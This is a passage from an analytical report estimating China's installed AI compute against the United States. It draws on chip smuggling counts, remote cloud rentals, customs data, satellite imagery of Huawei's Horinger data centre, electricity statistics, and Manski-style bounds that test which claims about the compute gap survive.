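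Searching for individual shipments finds far less. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or 0.4% of the Malaysian gap. This method can identify routes and who used them, but it is a poor basis for estimating a national total.

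### Compute rented abroad

Remote access makes up more than a third of ChinaTalk's total. The estimate gives each known project a range of possible sizes. The largest uncertainty concerns a cluster that ByteDance uses in the Malaysian state of Johor, with the American company Oracle. Alibaba and Tencent have projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia, and tender documents gave clues to rentals in other regions. A final multiplier allows for undiscovered rentals, but there is no more direct evidence for its size than for the smuggling detection rate.

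The four major American cloud providers could say what share of their compute serves companies headquartered in China, but none would when ChinaTalk asked.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use this compute for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader's comment on the article disputes this and seems right. The chips in a training cluster constantly exchange data inside the data centre, and only the training data and the finished model have to travel between countries. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

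The remote access estimate predates the American rule of November 2026. The new licence requirement, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the posts or products that people see. ByteDance might therefore lose access to chips for training large models while keeping many of those that run TikTok's recommendations. A future estimate would need to separate the two uses, since total rentals could fall much less than the compute available for training.

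### The total and the estimate from demand

ChinaTalk adds the low ends of the four ranges to get a low total of about 1.75 million H100e, and the high ends to get a high total of about 4.8 million. That is too wide for a 90% range if the four errors are independent, because all four terms are very unlikely to be near their lowest or highest values at once. Combining them as independent errors gives roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million.

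The wider range may still be more sensible to quote, because the errors may not be independent and ChinaTalk says it is confident only that the total is correct within an order of magnitude.

In a companion article, also for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino instead estimated how much compute China would need to train and serve its models, and arrived at about the same total of 2.8 million H100e. The two authors say they worked separately and compared notes only when they had finished.

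Chip sales and model workloads are different kinds of evidence, so an error in the smuggling estimate, for example, wouldn't automatically affect the demand estimate. The close agreement still looks partly lucky, because if both methods were sound and each had a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, their results would fall within 10% of each other less than one time in five. The agreement therefore supports the rough size of the total but doesn't narrow the range much.

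The methods should also give different answers if some chips are idle. A supply estimate includes every chip that China has acquired, including chips not yet installed, while a demand estimate covers only the compute that the work requires, unless the author adds an allowance for idle capacity. CAICT has described underused computing centres in China, so the supply estimate should be higher than the demand estimate. If the two match exactly, the supply estimate may be too low, the demand estimate may be too high, or idle chips may make up only a small part of the total.

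### What customs records show about the rest of the world

Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, released in October 2026, estimates every country's share instead of starting with China. It combines customs records with data on domestic production. The 72% American and 10% Chinese shares of compute added since 2022 come from this explorer.

The method works because manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, joining each processor to its memory, according to a news report by 商傳媒. Taiwan's exports therefore cover most of the world's supply near its source. Chips that China makes itself don't pass through Taiwanese customs, so the explorer also needs production data.

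The same report puts China's share at about 18% of chips but only 10% of compute. The average AI chip in China therefore has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere:

(10 ÷ 18) ÷ (90 ÷ 82) ≈ 0.5

The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

Customs records classify goods by a shared set of international codes, none of which covers AI chips alone. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses code 854231 as a stand-in for chips and code 847180 for servers. Countries imported $304 billion worth of goods under the chip code in 2023, but it covers processors and controllers of all kinds, including those in phones, cars and washing machines, so a rise in imports could have nothing to do with AI.

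More detailed national codes help, but they still require judgement. In *Trade in AI-Related Products*, Waugh (2026) used a language model to decide which ten-digit American codes cover products for AI infrastructure. By that classification, AI-related products made up 23% of US imports in 2025. The category includes far more than chips, so the percentage can't be converted to H100e.

Many chips also enter a country inside finished products. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) calculates that the United States should import about 15% of the world's chips, given the size of its economy, but trade data show only 3%. An AI chip that arrives in a server appears in trade data as a computer, so a count based on the trade code for chips would miss it.

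Adding chip imports to server imports can count the same chips twice. Suppose Taiwan sends $100 million of AI chips to Mexico, where a factory installs them in servers worth $150 million and ships those to the United States. Adding up all the imports gives $250 million, which includes the value of the chips twice. Subtracting Mexico's exports from its imports removes most of the double counting, but only if both countries record the goods under codes that the analyst has included. This route matters because Waugh finds that Mexico is a key trading partner for both US imports and US exports of AI-related products.

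Some trade databases do not list Taiwan, the most important exporter, separately. World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain* (2026) notes that BACI, the international trade database it uses, includes Taiwan in a group called "Other Asia, nes" (not elsewhere specified). An analyst would therefore have to use the figures for that group or Taiwan's own records.

Smuggling also affects the explorer's country shares. A Taiwanese export record may show a server's first destination, but not whether someone later moved it to another country. Without a correction, chips smuggled from Malaysia to China would count toward Malaysia's share instead of China's.

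### World chip sales as the denominator

Calculating a country's share of world compute also requires a world total. Epoch AI's AI Chip Sales database gives a total of about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's portion of that total by dividing Nvidia's AI revenue by its chip prices, then checks the result against the shipments Nvidia has disclosed.

ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100e would be 14% of that world total, measured by use. The 1.8 million H100e inside China would be 9%. Smuggled chips don't need to be added to the world total, because Nvidia or another designer had already sold them, but they do need to be subtracted from the total for whichever country or company appeared to have them.

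The database has gaps that could distort a country's share of world compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*, the data start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers, while ChinaTalk's count includes A100s bought from 2020 onwards. The database also omits 204,000 H100e from Chinese designers other than Huawei. Adding these chips would increase the world total by only 1%, but leaving them out of China's count would lower the estimate of compute inside China by about 11%.

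The date matters most because the world total is growing so fast. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The total stock has grown at a similar rate, so the 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 would have become about 32 million by the middle of 2026. A ten per cent share would therefore have risen from 2.0 million to 3.2 million H100e.

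China would have needed to add about 1.2 million H100e in the first half of 2026 to keep a 10% share of the world's stock. Huawei's expected output for the entire year is only 880,000 H100e. Unless smuggling or legal imports increased sharply, China's share had probably fallen below 10% by the middle of 2026.

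## Checking estimates against satellite images and electricity use

Estimates based on chip supply don't show where the chips ended up. Satellite images can help, because large AI data centres are visible from space and their cooling equipment limits how many chips they can run. Electricity statistics are a poor guide to national AI compute, even though every running chip draws power.

### From cooling equipment to power

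Huawei's data centre campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the best-studied AI sites in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined high-resolution images of its three zones, which have nearly identical three-storey buildings. The roofs in the West and South zones have many cooling towers and chillers, while the North zone's roofs have few or none. A rack of AI chips can use about ten times as much power as an ordinary rack, and almost all of that power turns into heat. Cottier and Bye therefore left out the North zone and counted four finished buildings in the other two.

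They then estimated each building's IT power, which is the power available to its computing equipment:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI works out each cooling unit's capacity from visible features, such as the number and width of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. For a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the model gave 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit.

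The model's estimates can be far off if researchers misidentify the cooling equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

### From power to compute

The four Horinger buildings have enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a dated log of the construction, gives only 170 MW for August 2026 because it assumes that some racks were empty and one building was not yet running.

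| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of four buildings | cooling model | 286 MW |
| Allow for empty racks | 286 MW × 76% | about 216 MW |
| Remove the building not yet running | 216 − 46 MW | 170 MW |
| Convert power to chips | 170 MW ÷ 1.5 kW per chip | about 113,000 chips |
| Convert chips to compute | 113,000 × 0.72 H100e | about 81,000 H100e |

The 1.5 kilowatts includes each chip's share of the server and network equipment. The 0.72 is an average for the two chip models that Epoch AI thinks are on the site, about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.

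Satellite images don't show the chips, so Epoch AI inferred the chip models from its estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips start running four months after Huawei sells them. The 90% range for the site is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e.

### The assumptions that matter most

The 76% is the reported rack occupancy for the whole Horinger New Area, which may differ from the rate in Huawei's own buildings. Changing only this number has a large effect:

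| Rack occupancy | IT power | Compute | Share of Colossus 2, the largest US site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 112 MW | 53,000 H100e | 5% |
| 60% | 134 MW | 64,000 H100e | 6% |
| 76% | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e | 7% |
| 100% | 224 MW | 107,000 H100e | 10% |

A mistake about the mix of the two Ascend models would change the estimated number of chips much more than the estimated total compute. The first building, which has both models, provides about 450 H100e per megawatt, and the two buildings with only 910Cs provide about 485.

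Assuming the wrong manufacturer would cause a far more serious error. If the same 170 MW powered Nvidia's B200s and B300s, the site would have about 200,000 H100e. Huawei's newer chips could also change the conversion from power to compute. Epoch AI expects the site's power to slightly more than double to 351 MW by early 2028, partly because of a further building with Ascend 950 chips, but its compute to rise only 74%, to 141,000 H100e.

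The third major assumption is that a building with moving fans is in full operation. Satellites record different colours at slightly different moments, so a moving fan leaves coloured "ghosts" in the image. The ghosts show that the cooling is on, but a building could run its fans with only some of its servers installed. Building 5, which Epoch AI counted as operational based on an image taken on 18 August, accounts for about 40,000 of the 81,000 H100e. If it was only half full that day, the site had about 61,000.

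Chip sales provide a check on the result. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have needed about 11% of them, which is plausible for Huawei's flagship site. The check isn't fully independent, because Epoch AI used the same sales data to help decide which chips to assume were there.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much AI compute as Horinger. The figures below are for August 2026, and those for the American site come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

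| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Horinger's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW | 18% |
| AI compute | 81,000 H100e | 1,112,000 H100e | 7% |
| Compute per megawatt | about 480 H100e | about 1,180 H100e | 41% |

Comparing by power instead of compute would make Horinger look about two and a half times as large relative to Colossus 2, because Nvidia's newer chips perform more operations per watt than Huawei's.

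The estimate for Colossus 2 is more reliable because SpaceX disclosed its chips in a stock market filing. The filing describes two clusters of 110,000 chips each and an expansion of at least 220,000. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, that comes to 1.1 million H100e. The cooling equipment visible in satellite images could support around 850 MW, about 10% less than the power estimate based on the chips.

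Most of the uncertainty in the 7% therefore comes from the Chinese site, and Horinger's 90% range equals 3% to 13% of Colossus 2's capacity. The share also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI has since raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1.475 million H100e, which would make Horinger's August capacity 5.5% of the American site's.

Power can be misleading within one country too. In early November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put Amazon's New Carlisle site first with 1,037 MW, ahead of Colossus 2, although New Carlisle has only about 818,000 H100e. A power-to-compute conversion factor from an old site will also underestimate the compute at a new one, because compute has grown faster than power. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months, while the record for power has doubled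 every ten.

### Why one site can't show a national total

Horinger has less than 5% of the compute that ChinaTalk estimates is inside China. *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (People's Daily Online, 2026) puts the capacity of Inner Mongolia, the region that includes Horinger, at 363,000 PFLOPS in August 2026. If that figure measures dense FP16 AI compute, Horinger provides a little over a fifth of it.

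Multiplying Horinger's compute by the number of large Chinese sites doesn't give a reliable total for China either. If China's 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each (as of June 2026) were all as large as Horinger, together they would have 4.2 million H100e. If each had only 10,000 Ascend 910Cs, together they would have about 400,000 H100e. The first figure is certainly too high, since Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. But the images of Horinger don't show where the total lies between the two figures.

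The ratio between the largest sites also depends on how concentrated each country's compute is. The American lead is 14 to 1 for this pair of sites but about 7 to 1 in Epoch AI's estimates by location. A country that spreads its chips across many medium-sized buildings will look weaker in a comparison of largest sites than in a national count.

Many data centres are hard to find. Those below about 100 MW get less news coverage and are harder to spot in images, although together they could hold a lot of compute. Some larger ones have no obvious external cooling. Epoch AI notes that a standard Amazon data centre can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips without visible fans.

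AI servers are even harder to identify in shared buildings. A telecoms company could put them on one floor of an ordinary data centre, and the roof might look much like its neighbours'. At Horinger's power use per chip, ten megawatts would run about 6,500 Ascend 910Cs. The North zone could contain a small cluster like this, and Epoch AI's method would count it as zero.

A building's size can also be misleading. Li reports that the Sugon 8000, the Chinese cluster built for 100,000 AI cards, cools its chips in liquid and fits in a hall of only about 2,000 square metres. An analyst who searched only for huge buildings would probably miss it, although the heat still has to leave the building, so outdoor equipment should give some clue.

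Even a perfect image wouldn't identify the developers who rent the chips. Outsiders also can't easily repeat all of the analysis. The Federation of American Scientists points out in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images themselves.

### Electricity as a national proxy

The national electricity figures that governments publish do little to fill these gaps, because most electricity goes to factories, homes and other uses unrelated to AI. China generated 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States in 2025, according to *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026). This affects how fast China can build data centers, but it doesn't show how much AI compute the country has.

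Data centre electricity use is more relevant to AI compute. Li compares about 170 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) for Chinese computing centres in 2025 with 192 TWh for American data centres in 2024. Taken at face value, these figures give the United States a lead of only 1.1 to 1.

China's National Energy Administration announced the Chinese figure in May 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say* (2026). Press reports don't explain what the agency counts as a computing centre. The American figure is an estimate by Smith and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. EPRI, another American research body, gives a range of 177–192 TWh for the same year.

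The first problem is that Smith and colleagues' figure of 464 TWh is a projection for 2028. It implies growth of about 25% a year from 2024. At that rate, American data centres would have used about 239 TWh in 2025, and the lead would be 1.4 to 1.

The choice of definition can change the ratio more than the choice of date. China also has a narrower statistic for companies in "internet data services". *人工智能从“训练为主”转向“训练与推理并重”* (2026), from China's state broadcaster's website 央视网, reports that these companies used just over 60 TWh in 2026 up to about mid-September, over 40% more than a year earlier. If that covers January to August, they used about 43 TWh in the same months of 2025 and perhaps 65 TWh in the whole year. Using 65 TWh for China instead of 170 TWh would give the United States a lead of about 3 to 1, even with the US total for 2024.

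Both main totals also include ordinary computing, such as websites, banking systems and stored files. A rough calculation suggests that AI accounts for less than a fifth of China's 170 TWh a year. ChinaTalk estimates that there are 1.8 million H100e inside China. If they all used as much power as Horinger's chips, about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, and ran at 70% of capacity on average, they would use about 32 TWh a year, including 40% extra for cooling and other equipment. The share could be higher, because China's many H20s need more power per H100e, or lower, because the chip estimate dates from 2026.

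Chips also differ in compute per watt. If typical American AI chips were as efficient as those at Colossus 2, and typical Chinese ones as efficient as those at Horinger, the United States would get about 2.5 times as much compute as China from the same amount of electricity. The true difference is probably smaller, because American companies still run older chips and China has many Nvidia chips.

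Together, these corrections can turn near parity in electricity use into a large US lead in compute. Suppose AI used 40% of the 239 TWh in the United States and 20% of the 170 TWh in China. That would be 96 TWh against 34, or 2.8 to 1, and the difference in efficiency would raise the lead in compute to about 7 to 1. The 40% and 20% are invented, so the example shows only that similar electricity totals are compatible with a lead that large, not that the lead is 7 to 1.

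Electricity use also depends on how busy the chips are. When Smith and colleagues assume that servers running AI models are busier and draw more power while idle, their estimate for American data centres in 2030 rises from 649 to 782 TWh with the same number of chips.

Forecasts for 2030 have the same weaknesses. *十五五”全国算力用电量预计年均新增1000亿千瓦时以上* (孙 and 杨, 2026) reports an official projection that Chinese computing will use 800 TWh, about 6% of the country's electricity. That is more than the 649 TWh projected for the United States, but it doesn't mean that China will have more AI compute.

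### What each method can settle

Satellite images are good at confirming that a site exists and has the equipment to run AI chips. They can also limit how much computing power a company can plausibly claim. After Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt, Epoch AI's images showed only about 350 MW of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. At the site's later ratio of compute to power, 350 MW would support roughly 410,000 H100 equivalents, compared with about 1.4 million for the 550,000 Blackwell chips advertised for the site.

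Analysts can use a series of images to date a building's progress. In March 2026, Building 4 at Horinger had cooling towers but also a crane overhead and no visible vapour, so Epoch AI didn't count it. By 12 May its fans were moving and cars were parked outside. For the fourth building, Epoch AI combined the images with a local government notice from September and allowed three months to install the servers. It expected the building to open on 22 December, which can be checked against a later image.

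Electricity records are more useful for particular sites than for whole countries. Yicai Global reports that 11 computing centres in northern Hebei freed up more than 100 MW within about ten minutes during an evening peak in August, so together they must have been drawing at least that much. A grid operator can measure the centres' power use but can't see what work the computers are doing, so it can't tell how much of the power went to AI.

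National electricity use gives only a loose upper limit on a country's AI compute. China's 170 TWh over a year averages about 19 gigawatts. If cooling and other overheads used a sixth of that power and the rest ran Horinger's mix of chips at full power, China would have had about 7.7 million H100e, more than three times its official total for June 2026.

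## Setting bounds and testing claims

China's electricity use allows a total of at most about 7.7 million H100e. This limit is too loose to serve as an estimate, but it can still rule out claims far above it. The economist Charles Manski has developed this way of reasoning, called partial identification, since 1989. An analyst finds the bounds of an unknown quantity, the lowest and highest values that the evidence allows, and keeps only the conclusions that hold for every value in that range.

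### When data are missing for a reason

Researchers often assume that data are "missing at random", meaning that the cases they didn't record resemble the ones they did. Manski (2026) argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* that this assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. It is especially doubtful for AI chips because some owners hide them. C4ADS, for example, warns that its count of diverted chips "almost certainly" understates the true number, since it covers six months of government records and includes only the chips those records explicitly mention.

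Manski's alternative begins with no assumption at all about the missing cases. For a country's share of world compute, the arithmetic is:

true share = (fraction recorded × share among recorded chips) + (fraction missing × share among missing chips)

The last term is unknown, so it could be anything from 0 to 100%. In the retired dataset of AI supercomputers, for example, the United States had about 75% of recorded performance and China about 15%. If the dataset covered 15% of world compute, the recorded American systems would make up 11% of the world total and the recorded Chinese systems 2%. The other 85% could be anywhere, so the true American share would lie between 11% and 96%, and the Chinese share between 2% and 87%. These ranges overlap, so without further assumptions the dataset doesn't establish which country has more compute.

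Bounds this wide have discouraged many researchers. The statistician William Cochran, who helped propose an early version of the method in 1954, later judged its bounds too wide to be useful. Manski answers that wide bounds show how much of a precise answer comes from the assumptions rather than the data. He recommends adding assumptions gradually, starting with the most believable. Stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions that deserve less trust, a trade-off he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty*, he writes that better data can ease this trade-off but not remove it.

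### Three estimates of China's compute

Chip sales and official statistics narrow the bounds on China's compute considerably. Three estimates for about the end of 2025 use the same definition, compute located in China:

| Source | Middle estimate (H100e) | Lowest to highest | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official total | 1.6 million | 1.1–1.6 million | capacity of computing facilities |
| ChinaTalk, without rentals abroad | 1.8 million | 1.1–3.0 million | chips that China has acquired |
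| Epoch AI, implied | 2.0 million | 1.5–2.8 million | chips that China has acquired |

The low end of the official range applies if operators reported their foreign chips at sparse ratings. ChinaTalk's range runs from the sum of its low estimates for legal imports, domestic production and smuggling to the sum of its high estimates.

The third row is based on two comparisons in Epoch AI's smuggling report. Epoch AI says its median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e is roughly a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. It also says that nearly 300,000 H100e of alleged diversion is about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which implies around 1.2 million from those two sources. Adding the low and high smuggling estimates to 1.2 million gives the range.

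These ranges can be narrowed to the part they share only if they all bound the same quantity. Manski calls the result an intersection bound. In his example, the survival rates for three doctors' patients lie between 40% and 70%, 20% and 60%, and 50% and 100%. If the true rate is the same for all three, it must be between 50% and 60%.

Intersecting the three ranges for China's compute in the same way would give 1.5 to 1.6 million H100e, which is far too precise. An intersection is valid only if all the ranges describe the same quantity and each contains the true value, and the official total may count different chips from the other two estimates. It is safer to keep the whole span, from 1.1 to 3.0 million.

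### Is the agreement evidence or coincidence?

The match between ChinaTalk and Epoch AI means little, because ChinaTalk uses Epoch AI's data for Huawei's chips and for legal imports.

The official total is the more informative one to compare, since Chinese agencies presumably don't rely on American estimates of Nvidia's sales. But it could match for the wrong reasons. Here are two invented accounts of how officials might have arrived at 1.6 million:

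- They counted every running chip correctly, smuggled ones included. About 12% of ChinaTalk's 1.8 million H100e had failed or were still waiting for installation, which leaves 1.6 million.
- They counted no smuggled chips and missed 15% of the others, which were in small clusters. However, they recorded legal imports at sparse ratings, doubling that part. The errors nearly cancel and the total comes to about 1.55 million.

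Nobody outside the agencies can tell which account is closer to the truth, because both predict the published number. How closely an estimate matches the official total also depends on which month's total is used. When ChinaTalk published its estimate in April 2026, the latest official total was 1.9 million, for March, so an analyst who wanted a closer match could have used that figure.

The agreement between the count of facilities and the count of chip supplies is still useful evidence against very large errors. If China had 5 million H100e, both counts would have to miss most of it. That could happen if the same owners hid their chips from everyone, as a military might. Smuggled chips in general are less likely to escape both counts, because reselling them is legal inside China and their owners have less to fear from Chinese officials than from American ones.

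### How much compute would China have to hide?

A break-even test calculates how much hidden compute China would need to match the United States, rather than estimating how much it has. Analysts can then judge whether the required amount is plausible.

The test needs a world total and each country's share of it. Epoch AI's sales data give about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. Its smuggling report implies about 22 million, since it equates 660,000 H100e with roughly 3% of the world's stock. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives a lower figure of 15 million from January 2026, which can serve as a cautious alternative.

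The test can use Epoch AI's figures for national shares, which are 72% for the United States and about 10% for China. These are shares of the compute added since 2022, but they are close to shares of the total stock because so little of today's compute is older. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the compute that existed at the start of 2022 would be about 1% of the total at the start of 2026.

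Let *U* be American compute and *C* China's known compute. If China's hidden chips are extra, meaning that no one has counted them anywhere, parity requires:

hidden compute = *U* − *C*

If the hidden chips are in the American count but are really in China, each one lowers the American total as well as raising the Chinese one, so China needs only half as many:

hidden compute = (*U* − *C*) ÷ 2

| World stock (H100e) | United States (72%) | China (10%) | Hidden compute needed, if extra | If diverted from the US count |
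|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 10.8 million | 1.5 million | 9.3 million | 4.7 million |
| 20 million | 14.4 million | 2.0 million | 12.4 million | 6.2 million |
| 22 million | 15.8 million | 2.2 million | 13.6 million | 6.8 million |

Any extra chips would have to be Chinese designs, because the world total already includes sales by Nvidia and the other large foreign designers. The largest known leak of this sort involved TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes how TSMC made about 3 million dies (the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits) for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company. RAND estimates their combined compute at about 1 million H100e. Parity would take twelve more leaks of that size, and this one isn't hidden, since estimates of Huawei's production already include many of the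 dies.

The electricity needed makes a secret stock of that size even less likely. At the Horinger data centre's ratio of power to compute, 12.4 million H100e of Huawei chips would need about 26 gigawatts. All of China's data centres used an average of about 19 gigawatts in 2025, including cooling and ordinary computing.

The electricity check is weaker for diverted chips, because they could be efficient Nvidia models. But 6.2 million H100e is 43% of American AI compute, and cloud companies and their auditors would have to overlook its loss.

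The high estimate for smuggling, 1.6 million H100e, is about a quarter of the 6.2 million that parity would require. Even if China's 10% included no smuggled chips and all 1.6 million came out of the American count, the United States would have 12.8 million H100e and China 3.6 million, a lead of about 3.6 to 1.

A more extreme case is to assume that every chip outside the United States and China is secretly in China. China's share would rise from 10% to 28%, and the American lead would be 2.6 to 1. For parity, China would still need to take another 22% of world compute from the United States, or nearly a third of all American chips.

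The 72% US share may be slightly too high for the end of 2025, because Epoch AI's data run into 2026, when the US share of new compute was larger. Removing the first half of 2026 lowers the figure to roughly 68%. Even if China had every other chip in the world, the United States would still lead by about 2 to 1.

The test also works for compute that Chinese developers use, including rentals abroad. ChinaTalk's high estimate of that total is 4.8 million H100e, including up to 1.8 million used remotely. Even if all the remote chips were in the United States and American developers used nothing abroad, the American lead in use would be (14.4 − 1.8) ÷ 4.8, or 2.6 to 1.

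### From bounds to a ratio

The same figures show what each additional assumption buys:

| Assumption | American lead in compute by location, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| every recorded chip outside the United States is in China | at least about 2 to 1 |
| China has between 1.1 and 3.0 million H100e | about 5 to 14 to 1 |
| China has between 1.6 and 2.0 million H100e | about 7 to 10 to 1 |

Most published ratios fall within the range in the last row. An essay in Freedom Frequency by Dan Wang of Stanford's Hoover Institution gives "roughly seven times", and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives about 9 to 1. The text of RAND's commentary gives "roughly 10 times", but its chart shows the United States at 77% and China at 12%, which is 6.4 to 1.

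Manski uses the term "dueling certitudes" for contradictory numbers that come from different assumptions and carry no error range. The people who produced the numbers may disagree only about which middle estimate to use. A 7 in one article and a 10 in another are therefore not enough to conclude that the gap has changed.

### Which claims survive

| Claim | Verdict | What the evidence allows |
|---|---|---|
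| The United States has more installed AI compute than China | supported | true throughout the range |
| The exact ratio | supported only as a range | about 5 to 14 to 1 by location at the end of 2025 |
| The gap is widening each year | supported only as a range | depends on the starting date and the measure |
| The United States has more capacity for frontier training | supported only as a range | the lead is clear, but its size is not |
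| How much AI compute either military has | unsupported | no public figure |
| The United States is ahead in AI capability by the same factor | unsupported | compute totals don't measure models |

**The yearly trend.** China's reported total rose 63% in the first nine months of 2026, from 1,590 to 2,592 EFLOPS. If world compute grew at the 2.5-fold annual rate that You reports for new chip sales, it roughly doubled over the same period and China fell further behind. But over the full year to September, China's total grew about 2.5-fold, matching that rate, because the full year includes the unexplained jump in the last quarter of 2025. The change of precision early in 2025 makes the earlier trend even less certain.

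The comparison also depends on the measure. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew much faster than its arithmetic capacity, but no one has published the index of agent capacity separately for China.

Forecasts need the same scrutiny. Epoch AI tested its own by supposing that in 2028 Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China could supply. Huawei's output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's. This is a good stress test because the assumption deliberately favors Huawei.

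The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* claims that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 wouldn't bring it to half of Nvidia's. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's numbers. A hundred times Huawei's estimated 2025 output is 53 million H100e, so Nvidia would have to ship more than 106 million in 2027, over four times what Epoch AI expects for 2026. The paper also considers a more useful example, in which the US exports 3 million H200s to China in a single year. That would add 3 million H100e and more than double China's stock, so a single policy decision could make any extrapolation of the trend obsolete.

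Errors can also favour China. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, write that Chinese chips could match Western ones in memory bandwidth as soon as the next generation if recent progress continues. By their own figures, this would take about ten years. Nvidia's B200 has 2.5 times the bandwidth of Huawei's 910C, and they put bandwidth growth at 24% a year for Chinese chips and 13% for others.

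**Frontier training.** A national total gives an upper limit on the largest training run, and known sites give a lower limit. Huawei's Horinger campus has about 81,000 H100e, so the most compute one Chinese developer could use for training is between that and about 2 million H100e. Parrack puts the advantage of a leading American developer over a Chinese counterpart at about 3.5 to 1, while the Institute for Progress gives 10 to 1 for the top five on each side.

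Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its compute when the United States couldn't. To do so, China would have to overcome the physical separation of the chips and the rivalry between their owners. Blablová and Rahman point out that dozens of Chinese developers share the supply, and that many of the chips are used to serve users rather than to train new models.

Claims about training are hard to judge without knowing the chip model. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Those chips would amount to 38,500 H100e if they match Huawei's 910C, but only 8,500 if they match Hygon's older chips. At 30% of peak performance, a very large training run of 10^26 operations would take about 100 days on the faster cluster and about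 460 on the slower one.

Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* reports that the Chinese military is investing heavily in AI and that advanced chips support it both directly and indirectly. Even if this is true, it doesn't establish how much compute serves military projects, and neither do civilian totals. The bounds on the military share therefore run from nearly zero to nearly everything.

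**Capability.** Wang puts the American lead in models at six to nine months and the lead in compute at roughly sevenfold. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also warns of a gap of up to nine months. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a sevenfold lead equals about two years of growth. The lead in models is much shorter, so readers cannot infer one lead from the other.

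### What the gap means

In the RAND commentary, Lennart Heim argues that total compute is America's real advantage even when Chinese models are nearly as good. A developer needs only a fraction of a country's compute to train one model, but a smaller total limits how many companies can work at the frontier, how many experiments they can run, and how many people they can serve. Heim compares AI systems to remote employees, and says a country with ten times the compute can employ roughly ten times as many.

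In the spring of 2025, Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones that year and warned Washington not to overreact. Wang's figures suggest that any parity didn't last. That doesn't weaken Heim's main argument, in which the quality of the best model is the less important measure.

Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, because researchers can't split every problem into parts that run at once. This is roughly a square-root relationship, so nine times the compute would make research about three times as fast. Deployment doesn't have this limit. If the United States had nine times China's compute, and each country used an amount equal to half of China's total for research, the United States would have 17 times as much left for other uses. If it had only five times China's compute, it would still have nine times as much left.

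Critics attack the step from chips to useful work. Liao, in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment*, argues that comparing single chips misses Huawei's strategy, which is to link many weaker chips so closely that they behave like one large computer:

| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Dense 16-bit performance | 300 PFLOPS | 180 PFLOPS |
| High-bandwidth memory | 49.2 TB | 13.8 TB |
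| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW |

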